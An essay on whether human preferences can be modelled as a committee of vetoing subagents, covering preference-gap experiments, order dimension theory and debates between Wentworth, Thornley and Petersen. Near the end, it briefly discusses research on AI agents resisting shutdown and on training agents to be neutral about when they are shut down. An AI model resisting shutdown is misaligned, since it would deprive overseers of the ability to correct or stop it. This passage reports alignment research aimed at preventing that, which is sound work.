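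It is hard to reward people for admitting that they don't know. Nielsen and Rigotti told participants that an algorithm would use their answers to estimate their tastes and choose a gamble for them at the end. The algorithm ignored every "don't know", so people had a reason to give that answer rather than guess and mislead it. The incentive is imperfect because participants knew little about how the algorithm worked, but they gave similar answers under two quite different algorithms.

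Thirty-nine percent of participants said at least once that they didn't know. These participants gave that answer in an average of 3.3 of their 50 comparisons, and nobody gave it more than 17 times. Ties were somewhat more common, at about 4.5 percent of comparisons. People took longest to answer when they said they didn't know.

Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that most of the gaps come from people not knowing how much risk they want to take, rather than from uncertainty about the word of the day. Among people who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43 percent reported a gap, compared with 36 percent of those who were sure. In another version, Nielsen and Rigotti stated the probability, and the share of people reporting gaps was the same. When they made the gambles more complex and ambiguous, the share rose to 76 percent. This suggests that gaps are more common in harder decisions, such as choosing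 a career, though the experiment didn't measure how much more common.

The same people also answered every question in a version that made them choose one of the two gambles. Their choices violated transitivity far more often in this version, and the pairs they had called tied or unranked explained about a third of these violations. Costa-Gomes and colleagues similarly found in 2022, using real goods, that people who could defer a choice at a small cost chose more consistently than people who had to choose. When people are forced to choose, no single answer shows the gaps in their preferences, but the gaps still lead to inconsistency across answers.

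Nielsen and Rigotti think that many gaps also go unreported. As evidence, they note that 95 percent of participants stated a strict preference in one version and the opposite in the other at least once. This is weak evidence, because a typical participant stated about 45 strict preferences. If each had only a 6 percent chance of reversing through a slip or a change of mood, about 94 percent of people would reverse at least one. Better evidence is that reversals were most common in the questions where other people said they didn't know.

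Some pairs that people decline to rank are tied. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou 2021), 138 people chose as many options as they liked from each of 50 menus, drawn from six bundles of gift cards worth £20 each. Anyone who chose a whole menu received a random item from it, which is harmless if the items are tied but risky if one is worse. For 100 participants, a ranking that allowed ties fitted at least 35 of the 50 choices. When 10,000 simulated people chose at random, no such ranking fitted more than 25 of any one person's choices. The best-fitting rankings contained at least one tie for 83 of the 100 participants.

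Gerasimou's analysis assumes that people can rank all the options, so it would count some cases where they can't as indifference. Someone who can't decide between a bookshop card and a restaurant card may tick both, as someone who values them equally might. Adding a pound to one of the bundles would help to tell the two cases apart.

### Cycles

Cycles would be stronger evidence against the committee model than gaps, since a committee that decides unanimously can't produce cycles. The best-known report of cycles is Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used five gambles in which a higher payoff came with a lower chance of winning. In a version with modern prices, they range from a 7 in 24 chance of $28.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $22.40. Neighbouring gambles differ by only 1 in 24 in their chance of winning. Someone might ignore this small difference and choose the higher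 payoff between neighbours, but choose the better chance between the first gamble and the last, which would make a cycle.

Tversky selected eight of 18 volunteers who seemed prone to cycles in a preliminary test, and had them choose from each of the ten pairs of gambles 20 times. People didn't always make the same choice from a given pair, so he counted one gamble as preferred to another if the person chose it at least half the time. By this measure, some of them had cyclic preferences.

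Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), show that this method can find a cycle where there is none. They imagine an adviser who meets a student three times a week and always picks the place closest to where she has just taught. Her ranking of the alumni centre, the library and the coffee shop on each day is one of these:

- Monday: alumni centre, library, coffee shop
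- Wednesday: library, coffee shop, alumni centre
- Friday: coffee shop, alumni centre, library

Over many weeks, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. These majorities form a cycle, even though her ranking on each day is transitive.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test whether a person could be using a complete ranking on every occasion, even if the ranking changes. If P(x, y) is the share of occasions on which the person chooses x over y, then for any three options

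P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

This holds because any ranking that puts x above y and y above z must also put x above z. The left side therefore can't exceed 1 on any single occasion, so its average can't either. The adviser just meets the condition, since ⅔ + ⅔ − ⅓ = 1. Someone who chooses x over y and y over z 90 percent of the time, but x over z only 70 percent of the time, violates it, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. When there are at most five options and a person must choose one from each pair, these inequalities are the only ones that someone whose ranking varies between occasions has to satisfy.

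Regenwetter and colleagues found that six of Tversky's eight participants violated some of the inequalities, but only one did so by more than chance could easily explain. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of gambles and more than 800 choices per person. Two of the resulting 54 sets of choices showed significant violations, both from the same student. They also reanalysed 107 sets of choices pooled across the participants in earlier studies. Four of these showed significant violations, about as many as chance would produce.

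This is good evidence that cycles are less common than psychologists had thought, but not that people never have them. For example, suppose someone prefers x to y, y to z and z to x on half of occasions, and has the reverse cycle on the other half. They choose each option half the time in every pair, so they satisfy all the inequalities without ever having a ranking. Birnbaum criticised the method in 2011 and contrasted it with a model in which each person has one true set of preferences during a block of trials and makes random errors. To distinguish the two models, we need to look at which answers a person gives together, as well as how often they give each one.

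Choices with many possible answers provide a stricter test. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed the choices of 154 people who repeatedly divided a budget among three assets at different prices. Each asset paid out in a different state of the world. Only 20 people made choices that fitted a utility function perfectly. But by the usual measure, at least 68 percent wasted less than 10 percent of their budget through inconsistency. This experiment also forced people to choose, so some of the inconsistency may come from gaps in their preferences.

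### Which kind of order fits best?

In the model of changing rankings, a person has several rankings and uses one at a time. If all the rankings agree about a pair of options, the person always chooses the same one. If they disagree, the person's choice varies, and the unanimity rule would leave the pair unranked. We can't tell from forced choices whether the person doesn't rank the two options or has a firm preference that changes from day to day.

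Experimenters can distinguish more kinds of order only if they let people decline to choose. Regenwetter and Davis-Stober (2012), in *Behavioral variability of choices versus structural inconsistency of preferences*, tested whether people's preferences form *strict weak orders*, rankings that allow ties. Their earlier work had used five gambles and let people say they were indifferent. In both cases, choices fitted a model in which every answer comes from a strict weak order, though not always the same one.

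This is a restrictive model, as we can see by counting the possible orders on five options.

| Kind of order | Orders on five options | Most subagents needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking without ties | 120 | 1 |
| Strict weak order (ranking with ties) | 541 | 1 |
| Semiorder (one scale, fixed threshold) | 2,371 | 2 |
| Interval order (one scale, varying precision) | 3,451 | 2 |
| Any partial order | 4,231 | 2 |

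Each kind includes all the orders in the rows above it. If strict weak orders are enough to explain people's choices, semiorders, interval orders and general partial orders can explain them too, but the extra orders they allow aren't needed. On the face of it, this is the strongest evidence that human preferences have special structure, since only about one in eight partial orders on five options is a strict weak order.

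However, gambles like Tversky's are poorly suited to finding gaps. Compared with any other gamble, each has a better chance or a better payoff, but never both. Someone who refused every trade-off between chance and payoff would leave all five gambles unranked, which is also a strict weak order with all five tied. The four pizzas at the start had the same problem until the menu included a free drink. To rule out ties, an experiment has to include some options that are clearly better versions of others.

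The urn experiment had such options, because urn A was clearly better with more winning balls. Someone who can't rank urn B against urn A with either 40 or 45 winning balls doesn't have a strict weak order. More than a third of the people in the first experiment used the random device at least three times. If they did so because they couldn't rank the urns, they don't have a semiorder either, since in a semiorder no state can be unranked against all three states in a chain where each is better than the next. Their preferences would still fit an interval order, in which urn B is harder to judge than urn A.

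A small addition to the experiment would test whether an interval order can describe people's preferences. Suppose we offer urn B with a prize of €16 as well, and that the value of a bet is proportional to its prize. Someone who thinks that urn B has between 33 and 47 winning balls can't rank either bet on urn B against urn A with 40 or 45. But they prefer 45 winning balls to 40, and €16 to €15. Fishburn showed that an interval order can't contain two ranked pairs like these, with no ranking across the pairs. So if Cettolin and Riedl's explanation is correct, some people's preferences don't fit any single scale, however imprecise.

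### Refusals to trade

Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca asked people about acts such as destroying natural forests, and some said these acts would be wrong however great the benefits. In 1997, Baron and Spranca called the values behind such answers *protected values*. People with protected values also tended to care less about the amount of harm, as if destroying a small forest were just as bad as destroying a large one.

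If people mean this literally, their preferences violate one version of continuity, the Archimedean property. Under this property, someone who would welcome a new medicine should still welcome it if developing it carries a small enough risk to a forest. Someone who treats protecting the forest as an absolute value would reject the medicine at any level of risk.

Many people who say they would never trade away a value, which psychologists call a protected value, do not mean it literally. Baron and Leshner tested this in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000). When they asked people to think of cases where the benefits might be great enough to justify the trade, many withdrew their absolute refusal. People were also more willing to override a protected value when the harm was small and unlikely.

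Philip Tetlock and colleagues found in 2000 that people find some trade-offs offensive even to consider. In one of their stories, a hospital administrator has to decide whether to spend a million dollars on a child's transplant or on the hospital's other needs. Readers thought worse of him if he deliberated for long, even when he saved the child, but they thought better of him for deliberating when he had to choose between two children. A refusal to put a price on a life may therefore partly reflect what people think a decent person would say.

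A refusal to trade could also mean two different things for the committee. Someone who ranks forests above any amount of money should be willing to spend everything they have to save one more, and their ranking is complete, with no gap. Someone who wouldn't sell a forest at any price, but also wouldn't give up their home to save another, has a gap between forests and money. A survey with questions only about acceptable losses can't distinguish these two people.

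The committee also doesn't necessarily shrink when a person gives up a refusal to trade one value for the other. If they settle on a definite rate of exchange, one subagent can represent both values. But they may just move from "never" to "only for a great deal", a change that doubled the committee in the earlier example with three goods. Baron and Leshner's results show that many people's rates are not infinite, but not that those rates are definite.

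### How many axes of value?

Surveys of values often produce short lists. Since the early 1990s, Shalom Schwartz has asked people in many countries how important various values are to them. He sorts the values into ten basic kinds, such as security, achievement and benevolence, and arranges them in a circle, with values that tend to matter to the same people close together. Two dimensions describe most of the circle. One runs between openness to change and conservation, and the other between concern for oneself and concern for others.

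However, differences between people do not show that any one person's preferences have gaps. If people who value tradition tend not to value novelty, the two values belong on opposite sides of the circle. But each of those people may have a firm view of how much novelty is worth giving up for a given amount of tradition, and so need only one subagent. Conversely, everyone could give the same ratings and still not know how to trade one value for another.

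Lists of what matters to a single person can be much longer. For *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014), Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Szembrot compiled 136 aspects of well-being from psychology, philosophy and economics. Some 4,600 Americans then chose between pairs of options that differed in several aspects. Aspects related to family, health, security and freedom had some of the largest weights. The method estimates how much of one aspect is worth a given amount of another, so it assumes that definite rates exist. A person who cares about all 136 aspects needs only one subagent if such rates do exist, but would need 136 if the aspects were independent and the person refused every trade among them.

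Two 2025 papers on language models, *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* by Shenfeld and colleagues and *LoRe* by Bose and colleagues, also describe many people's judgements with a few dimensions. Their methods give each chatbot answer several scores that are the same for all users, then add them using weights that differ between users. Shenfeld and colleagues could estimate a new user's weights from about ten of that user's responses.

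This success suggests that people's tastes in chatbot answers vary in only a few main ways. It doesn't show whether each person has few gaps, because the method gives every user fixed weights and therefore a complete ranking. To learn about gaps, we would need to let each user's weights vary within a range. Even if three scores then fit the data very well, that wouldn't limit the size of the committee, just as with indefinite rates of trade between goods.

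### Can rankings capture incommensurable values?

Another doubt is whether any set of rankings can describe human values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of someone who can stay in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The two options may be good and bad in such different ways that it makes no sense to say which is better.

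The paper proposes that people make decisions like this in three stages. They first judge the options by each of their values separately. Then they try to weigh the values against one another. How they do this depends on the context, and they may not succeed. Finally, they choose an action based on whatever ranking results. On this view, people construct preferences when they need them instead of looking them up.

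*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* describes systematic differences between two ways of asking people for their preferences. In one, people choose between two options that differ on two criteria. In the other, they fill in a missing value to make the two options equally good. The answers often imply opposite preferences, which is hard to explain if people are reporting a ranking they already have.

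Incommensurable values alone are not a problem for the committee model, though. The emigrant's dilemma is a gap, and a committee can represent it with one subagent for freedom and one for security. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* itself recommends representing such gaps by giving each option several scores instead of one. If there are finitely many options and the person's strict preferences contain no cycles, some committee reproduces those preferences.

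Dependence on context is harder to handle. We can treat the same option in two contexts as two different states, as with the traveller choosing between New York and Boston. But if context includes the way a question is asked, the number of states grows quickly.

The committee also leaves out people's reasons. One person may refuse to emigrate because they value voting, and another because they promised their parents they would stay. If they would accept and refuse the same changes, the same committee represents both. Unless the states include promises, we can't tell from the committee that the second person might leave if their parents released them from the promise. This limits what a committee can explain, but it can still reproduce the preferences.

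### Too few options

Even if people's answers were perfectly reliable, we could learn little from these experiments about the size of the committee. No experiment with only five gambles can reveal a third subagent. Nielsen and Rigotti used 25 gambles, but people compared them only with the two reference gambles, so they compared only 47 of the 300 possible pairs. Two subagents can reproduce any consistent set of answers about those 47 pairs if we assume nothing about the rest, because we can separately place each of the other gambles relative to the two reference gambles in each subagent's ranking.

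The options are also very simple, since two amounts of money fully describe each of the 25 gambles. World states may differ in thousands of respects that matter to people. The gaps increased when the gambles became more complex, which suggests that simple gambles are a poor guide to choices between world states.

A small experiment could still show that someone needs many subagents. Finding a standard example with 2m options in a person's preferences is enough to establish that they need at least m subagents. We would ask the person to compare each of the m lower options with each of the m upper ones, which takes m² questions. Testing for six subagents this way would take twelve options and 36 questions, fewer than Nielsen and Rigotti's participants answered in one version of their experiment. But it is hard to know which twelve options to ask about, and failing to find the pattern in one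 set of jobs or gambles wouldn't show that it is absent from the rest of the person's preferences.

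## Does the number change if the subagents bargain or vote by another rule?

The number of subagents needed depends heavily on the rule that combines their rankings. Every count so far is for subagents that each have a veto, and some preferences over 1,024 states then require 512 of them. If we can choose a different rule for each person, 21 subagents are enough for any preferences over those states. But the same 21 rankings then work for everyone, and only the rule differs between people. It is also unclear whether subagents would keep their vetoes, since they can sometimes all gain by giving some up.

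### Rules other than the veto

A commenter on *Why Subagents?* credited the model's results to the unanimity rule. Wentworth agreed but added that a system such as a market can follow the rule without looking like a committee. Another reader asked whether a majority of subagents decides what a person pays attention to. The reply was that some subagents may be strong enough to block a given decision, and if we count only those, the mind again looks like a unanimous committee.

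Mathematicians have studied a very general version of this question. The *Boolean dimension* of an order is the smallest number of complete rankings from which some fixed rule can recover it. In the definition given by *Comparing Dushnik-Miller Dimension, Boolean Dimension and Local Dimension* (Barrera-Cruz, Prag and colleagues, 2017), each pair of states x and y gets a list of d yes/no answers, which record whether each of d rankings places y above x. The rule labels each of the 2^d possible lists "preferred" or "not preferred", and it has to give the right label for every pair of states.

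The unanimity rule is the special case in which only a list of d yeses means "preferred". The Boolean dimension is therefore never larger than the order dimension, and it can be much smaller. Trotter and Walczak (2017), in *Boolean dimension and local dimension*, give four rankings that are enough for a standard example of any size. Here they are from worst to best:

1. a₁, a₂, …, a_m, b₁, b₂, …, b_m
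2. a_m, …, a₂, a₁, b_m, …, b₂, b₁
3. b₁, a₁, b₂, a₂, …, b_m, a_m
4. b_m, a_m, …, b₂, a₂, b₁, a₁

A change counts as an improvement if rankings 1 and 2 both favour it and at least one of rankings 3 and 4 does too. The only changes that rankings 1 and 2 both favour are those from an a to a b. Ranking 3 puts b_j above a_i when j is larger than i, and ranking 4 does so when j is smaller. Neither does when i and j are equal, and this is the one exception the standard example requires. Under this rule, these four subagents are enough for the agent with thirty features, which needed 537 million when each subagent had a veto.

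Trotter and Walczak prove that if some rule can reproduce an order with one, two or three rankings, the same number of vetoing subagents can do it too. So another rule can reduce the number of subagents only if the veto requires at least five, and no order on fewer than ten states requires that many. In an experiment with five gambles, the choice of rule therefore makes no difference to the count. An agent that wants all of three pizza toppings needs three subagents under any rule, and one that wants all of four needs four. *Boolean dimension of a Boolean lattice* (2023) studies the same question for more toppings, where N rankings are always enough for N toppings.

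### The same 21 rankings for everyone

Nešetřil and Pudlák proved in 1989 that the Boolean dimension of an order on n states is at most a constant multiple of log n. A method that Felsner, Mészáros and Micek (2017) use for another purpose in *Boolean dimension and tree-width* shows why. It uses only the order of two states in three rankings to determine whether each state belongs to a given set. With a small change, all the sets can share one of the three rankings.

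Choose any ranking of the states as a reference, and add two subagents for each yes/no feature. For the feature "warm", both subagents rank every warm state below every other state. The first keeps the reference order among the warm states and reverses it among the rest. The second reverses that order among the warm states and keeps it among the rest.

If the partners agree about x and y, exactly one of the two states is warm, and it is the one they both rank lower. If they disagree, the states are either both warm or both not warm, and we can tell which by checking which partner agrees with the reference ranking. With N features, we can therefore work out the complete descriptions of both states from 2N + 1 rankings, or 21 rankings for ten features. The rule can then be a table that gives the person's preference for each pair of descriptions.

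We can't do much better. There are (n!)^d ways to choose d rankings of n states and 2^(2^d) possible rules for combining them. Sixteen subagents and 1,024 states allow about 2^205,840 combinations, but there are at least 2^262,144 partial orders on those states, so almost every order needs at least 17 subagents, even with the best possible rule. Leaving out rules that would approve both a change and its reverse raises this to 18. Nešetřil and Pudlák also found that some orders need a constant multiple of log n rankings, and *Boolean Dimension, Components and Blocks* (2018) describes their upper limit as essentially the best possible.

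The number of subagents falls only because we are free to choose the rule. The 21 rankings only encode descriptions of the states, so they are the same for a saint and a miser. Only the table distinguishes the two, and it has more than a million entries. Trotter and Walczak report that the rule from the 1989 proof has a formula whose length grows like n² log n, which is no shorter than a list of the person's preferences.

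If everyone must instead use the same rule, whatever it is, then d subagents can produce at most (n!)^d orders, the same limit as with the veto. The earlier counting argument therefore still applies, and almost every order on 1,024 states needs at least 30 subagents.

| Rule | Standard example on 1,024 states | Almost every order on 1,024 states |
|---|---|---|
| Every subagent has a veto | 512 | About 256 |
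| Another rule, the same for everyone | Depends on the rule | At least 30 |
| The best rule for each order | 4 | 18 to 21 |

The commenter's test was whether the number of subagents grows faster than log n. If we can choose the rule freely, every order passes, including the arbitrary ones the test was meant to exclude. So the test is informative only if we fix the rule in advance.

For some families of preferences, no rule keeps the number of subagents fixed. Barrera-Cruz and colleagues prove this for interval orders, where a person judges states on one scale with varying precision. Suppose a person prefers z to x but can't rank y against either, because the estimate for y overlaps the estimates for both. For any fixed number of subagents, if the scale has enough grades, Ramsey's theorem guarantees three such states for which every subagent ranks y against x in the same direction as z against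 y. Each subagent's ranking is transitive, so it also ranks z against x in that direction. The rule then receives the same answers for x and z as for x and y, so it must get at least one pair wrong.

### A veto only over some states

Wentworth's more modest prediction about people was that a subagent can veto decisions that directly affect what it cares about. A measure that Torsten Ueckerdt proposed in 2016 fits this idea well. Each subagent ranks only some of the states and can veto only changes between those states. We count how many subagents rank each state, rather than how many there are in total, and take the largest count. The *local dimension* of an order is the smallest value this largest count can have across all sets of subagents that produce the order.

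For the standard example, the local dimension is three. Two subagents rank every state, using rankings 1 and 2 from the list above. Each matched pair also has its own subagent, which ranks a_i above b_i and ignores all other states. With 1,024 states this makes 514 subagents, two more than before, but at most three of them rank any given state. A mind could therefore have hundreds of subagents of this kind, with at most three influencing any one decision.

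Some large committees can't be divided so that each state involves only a few subagents. Trotter and Walczak cite orders on n states whose local dimension is of order √n, or around 10^45 for 300 features. They also construct orders with a local dimension of four for which no fixed number of rankings is enough under any rule, so having few subagents per state doesn't imply a low Boolean dimension.

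### Majorities and weighted sums

Under majority rule, the committee accepts a change if more subagents gain than lose. With two subagents whose rankings have no ties, this is the same as unanimity. With three, it can produce cycles, as it would if each subagent held one of the adviser's three daily rankings of places to meet her student. Anyone could then take money from the committee repeatedly by charging it for each trade around the cycle.

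McGarvey proved in 1953 that majority votes can produce any pattern of preferences, including cycles. His proof uses two subagents for each pair in which y should beat x. Both rank y just above x, but one puts all the other states below these two and the other puts them above, in the reverse order, so their votes cancel on every other pair. We would therefore learn nothing about someone's preferences from knowing that a majority vote produced them, whereas the preferences of a committee with vetoes can't have cycles.

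Preventing cycles doesn't require unanimity. If one particular subagent can veto every change, every accepted change moves up that subagent's ranking, so a series of changes can never return to its start. Gambosi, Nešetřil and Talamo included such a member in their original definition of Boolean dimension. Trotter and Walczak consider the purpose of this restriction unclear, since it doesn't make the resulting preferences transitive, but it would protect a committee from being used as a money pump.

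If the committee instead multiplies each subagent's utility by a fixed weight and accepts any change that raises the total, the total is itself a utility function. One subagent can then represent the preferences, however many parts the mind has. Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if a group and its members all maximise expected utility with the same beliefs, and the group respects any preference that all its members share, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs.

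### A contract between two subagents

Wentworth now doubts the committee model because Nate Soares persuaded him that subagents with vetoes have a reason to turn themselves into something like a weighted sum. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, the character N argues that a market of competent traders should avoid preferences that depend on its history, because they make it pass up certain gains.

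*Why Not Subagents?*, which Wentworth wrote with David Lorell, works this out with another pizza example. John and David must share a pizza, and they start with plain cheese. They get three offers to swap their current pizza for a different one chosen at random, and they accept an offer only if both prefer the new one. The utilities in the table below come from the post. The chances assume that each of the other four pizzas is equally likely to be offered.

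| Pizza | John's utility | David's utility | Sum | Final chance with vetoes | Final chance with the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4/64 | 1/64 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 | 4 | 9/64 | 9/64 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 | 5 | 14/64 | 17/64 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 8 | 37/64 | 37/64 |

John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. If they have mushroom and are offered anchovy and then pepperoni, they can still get pepperoni by refusing the anchovy. But if they are offered only anchovy when they have mushroom, and only pepperoni when they have anchovy, they refuse both. Over many evenings, they would both do better if John accepted some swaps from mushroom to anchovy and David accepted some from anchovy to pepperoni, because together these swaps replace some mushroom with pepperoni, which they both prefer.

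They can arrange this with a contract before the first offer. John gives up his veto on swaps from mushroom to anchovy. David agrees to a random draw that removes his veto on swaps from anchovy to pepperoni with probability 2/3. The chance of ending with anchovy then stays the same, and a probability of 3/64 moves from mushroom to pepperoni. Both gain, whatever their utilities for anchovy. If David gave up his veto for certain, they would end with anchovy less often, and he would gain only if his preference for anchovy over pepperoni were weak enough.

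If David loses his veto in the draw, the two of them together have a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. The summed utilities in the table give the same order. If he keeps his veto, only pepperoni and anchovy remain unranked against each other, and a utility function can treat them as tied.

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences *strongly incomplete* if some state is unranked against two others, one of which is preferred to the other. In the original example, mushroom pizza was such a state once pepperoni was available both with and without a free drink. They argue that strongly incomplete preferences always allow a contract that makes every subagent better off. They also argue that a single utility function can represent any other preferences if the remaining gaps are counted as ties. If they are right, subagents who keep signing contracts until nobody can gain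 from a further one would end up as a single utility maximiser. The same should happen to a market, and until it does, someone could make money by arranging the missing contracts.

### What the contract requires

Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as an intuitive outline and list several of its weak points. One is that John and David must agree about which offers are likely. If John expects many more chances to swap mushroom for anchovy than David does, there may be no probability that both find attractive, although they could then bet against each other. Critch and Russell showed in 2017 that Harsanyi's result also fails when members have different beliefs. In an efficient arrangement, the weights then shift over time towards the members whose beliefs have predicted events better, so no fixed weighted sum describes the group.

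The contract must also be enforceable, because when an anchovy pizza arrives, John would rather keep his mushroom one. Traders in a market can go to court, but it is much less clear what would hold one part of a person to a bargain with another. The argument also leaves open which contract the subagents would choose when several are available, and they might fail to agree on any.

The least natural assumption is that John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. During trades, they judge each pizza only by how much they like it and never accept a worse one in the hope of swapping it later. *Why Not Subagents?* suggests that this combination makes sense if evolution or a designer fixes the preferences in advance. If John and David also looked ahead while trading, we would have to replace their utilities with the value of holding each pizza given the offers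 still to come. Those values change as time runs out, so the contract would have to specify a policy instead of a fixed ranking.

### Avoiding the loss without a contract

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that the loss comes from the short-sighted veto and not from the gaps in the preferences. He has proposed using such gaps to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down. His *Caprice Rule* compares whole sequences of trades. An agent that follows it never chooses a sequence if another available one ends in a state that every subagent likes at least as much and some subagent likes more. It chooses arbitrarily among the rest.

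Suppose such an agent has a mushroom pizza and knows that it can swap it for anchovy and then the anchovy for pepperoni. The short-sighted veto would leave it with mushroom. The Caprice Rule forbids keeping the mushroom pizza, because pepperoni is available and better for both subagents. The agent may end with either anchovy or pepperoni, and it still has no ranking between them. A contract would bring no further gain. The agent must foresee the second offer, but subagents also need foresight to sign a useful contract.

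The philosopher Johan Gustafsson objects to such rules. Suppose an agent turns down state A for an unranked state B, and can then swap B for A−, a slightly worse version of A. The rule forbids the swap because A was available earlier. But A is no longer available, and A− is not worse than any remaining option. Gustafsson argues that a rational agent at this point has no reason to care about what it could have had before. If he is right, the gaps do leave a rational agent open to loss. This disagreement about whether past options can matter is older than the debate about subagents. According to an *Editors' Note* to an exchange between philosophers, Teddy Seidenfeld argued that giving up independence makes a person's decisions incoherent over time, while Isaac Levi's way of giving up completeness does not.

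Sami Petersen turned Thornley's kind of reply into theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). An agent that follows his rule, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, discards every plan that is worse than another available plan, along with any plan tied with a discarded one. It chooses freely among the rest, but avoids plans that were worse than some alternative at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that this agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The result holds under uncertainty and for decision trees of any size, which addresses Wentworth's suspicion that Thornley's examples worked only because they included so few trades.

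Petersen also asks whether the agent's gaps would gradually close as it makes more choices, which he calls *trammelling*. To show why they need not, he gives the example of a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict which one it will reach, but it could have chosen either at the start, and could choose differently next time. Some gaps can close if the agent later discovers options it had never considered. Petersen shows that this has a limit when the options form separate classes, with every pair ranked within a class and no pair ranked across classes. The agent can then still choose arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are classes.

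This limit applies only when options fall into separate classes, ranked within each class but not across classes. Such preferences need only two vetoing subagents, however many classes there are. John and David's pizzas don't form such classes, because mushroom and anchovy are both ranked against sausage but not against each other. For preferences like these, Petersen guarantees only that the choice stays arbitrary among options that are all unranked against one another and not worse than any other option.

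### What each side grants

Both sides now agree that a short-sighted agent with vetoes can lose out. In an exchange under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that Petersen's agent chooses a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences consistent with that plan, which would close all the gaps in its preferences immediately. Petersen replied that one choice doesn't reveal a preference, because the agent might choose differently if it faced the same options again.

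Wentworth then said that an agent with a real gap between two kinds of outcome should refuse to spend resources on switching between them. He left open whether an agent that follows Petersen's rule would refuse, and called this his main crux. Another commenter suggested it might not refuse if it could move from state A to a state B that it doesn't rank against A, and from there to an improved version of A. The agent would then have to either cross the gap or miss the improvement. Petersen answered that the agent may also stop at B, so the rule doesn't force it towards either kind of outcome.

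Petersen conceded that his case against trammelling is partly conceptual when the agent knows all its future options, and that he can't rule out trammelling for every option when the agent doesn't know them all. He also distinguished a single agent with gaps in its preferences from an agent built from subagents, where he thought collusion between the subagents seemed to be the major initial obstacle. The contract argument is therefore strongest if people really contain subagents, as Wentworth once suspected, and weaker if subagents are only a way of describing a person's preferences.

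Petersen and Wentworth also counted subagents differently. For three courses of events, where the first is better than the second and the third is unranked against both, Petersen listed five subagents, one for each complete ranking consistent with the preferences, including rankings with ties. Wentworth called the full set overkill, since two are enough to determine the order. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, a later paper on Thornley's proposal, uses preferences of this form. It describes training AI agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, so that they are neutral about when they get shut down.

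### Would the number last?

If contracts do complete people's preferences, the number of subagents will eventually fall to one, but it may rise first, even while someone is steadily resolving their indecision. For example, someone who ranks only one pair among twelve options needs two subagents. If they then settle 29 of the other pairs, their preferences can become the standard example with m = 6, which needs six.

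We can't tell from the gaps that people report in experiments whether such a process is under way. A person loses something by having a gap only if their opportunities lead from one option, through a second that they can't rank against the first, to a third that is better than the first. Laboratory choices between two gambles rarely have this form, so people could leave those gaps unsettled while losing almost nothing.

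If Thornley and Petersen are right, a person who plans ahead can keep their gaps permanently, and the number of subagents stays as large as their preferences require. But we could then no longer infer those preferences from single trades. Someone who has mushroom and expects an offer of pepperoni will accept anchovy first, even though one of their subagents ranks it below mushroom. To count the subagents, we would have to find out which whole plans the person rules out.
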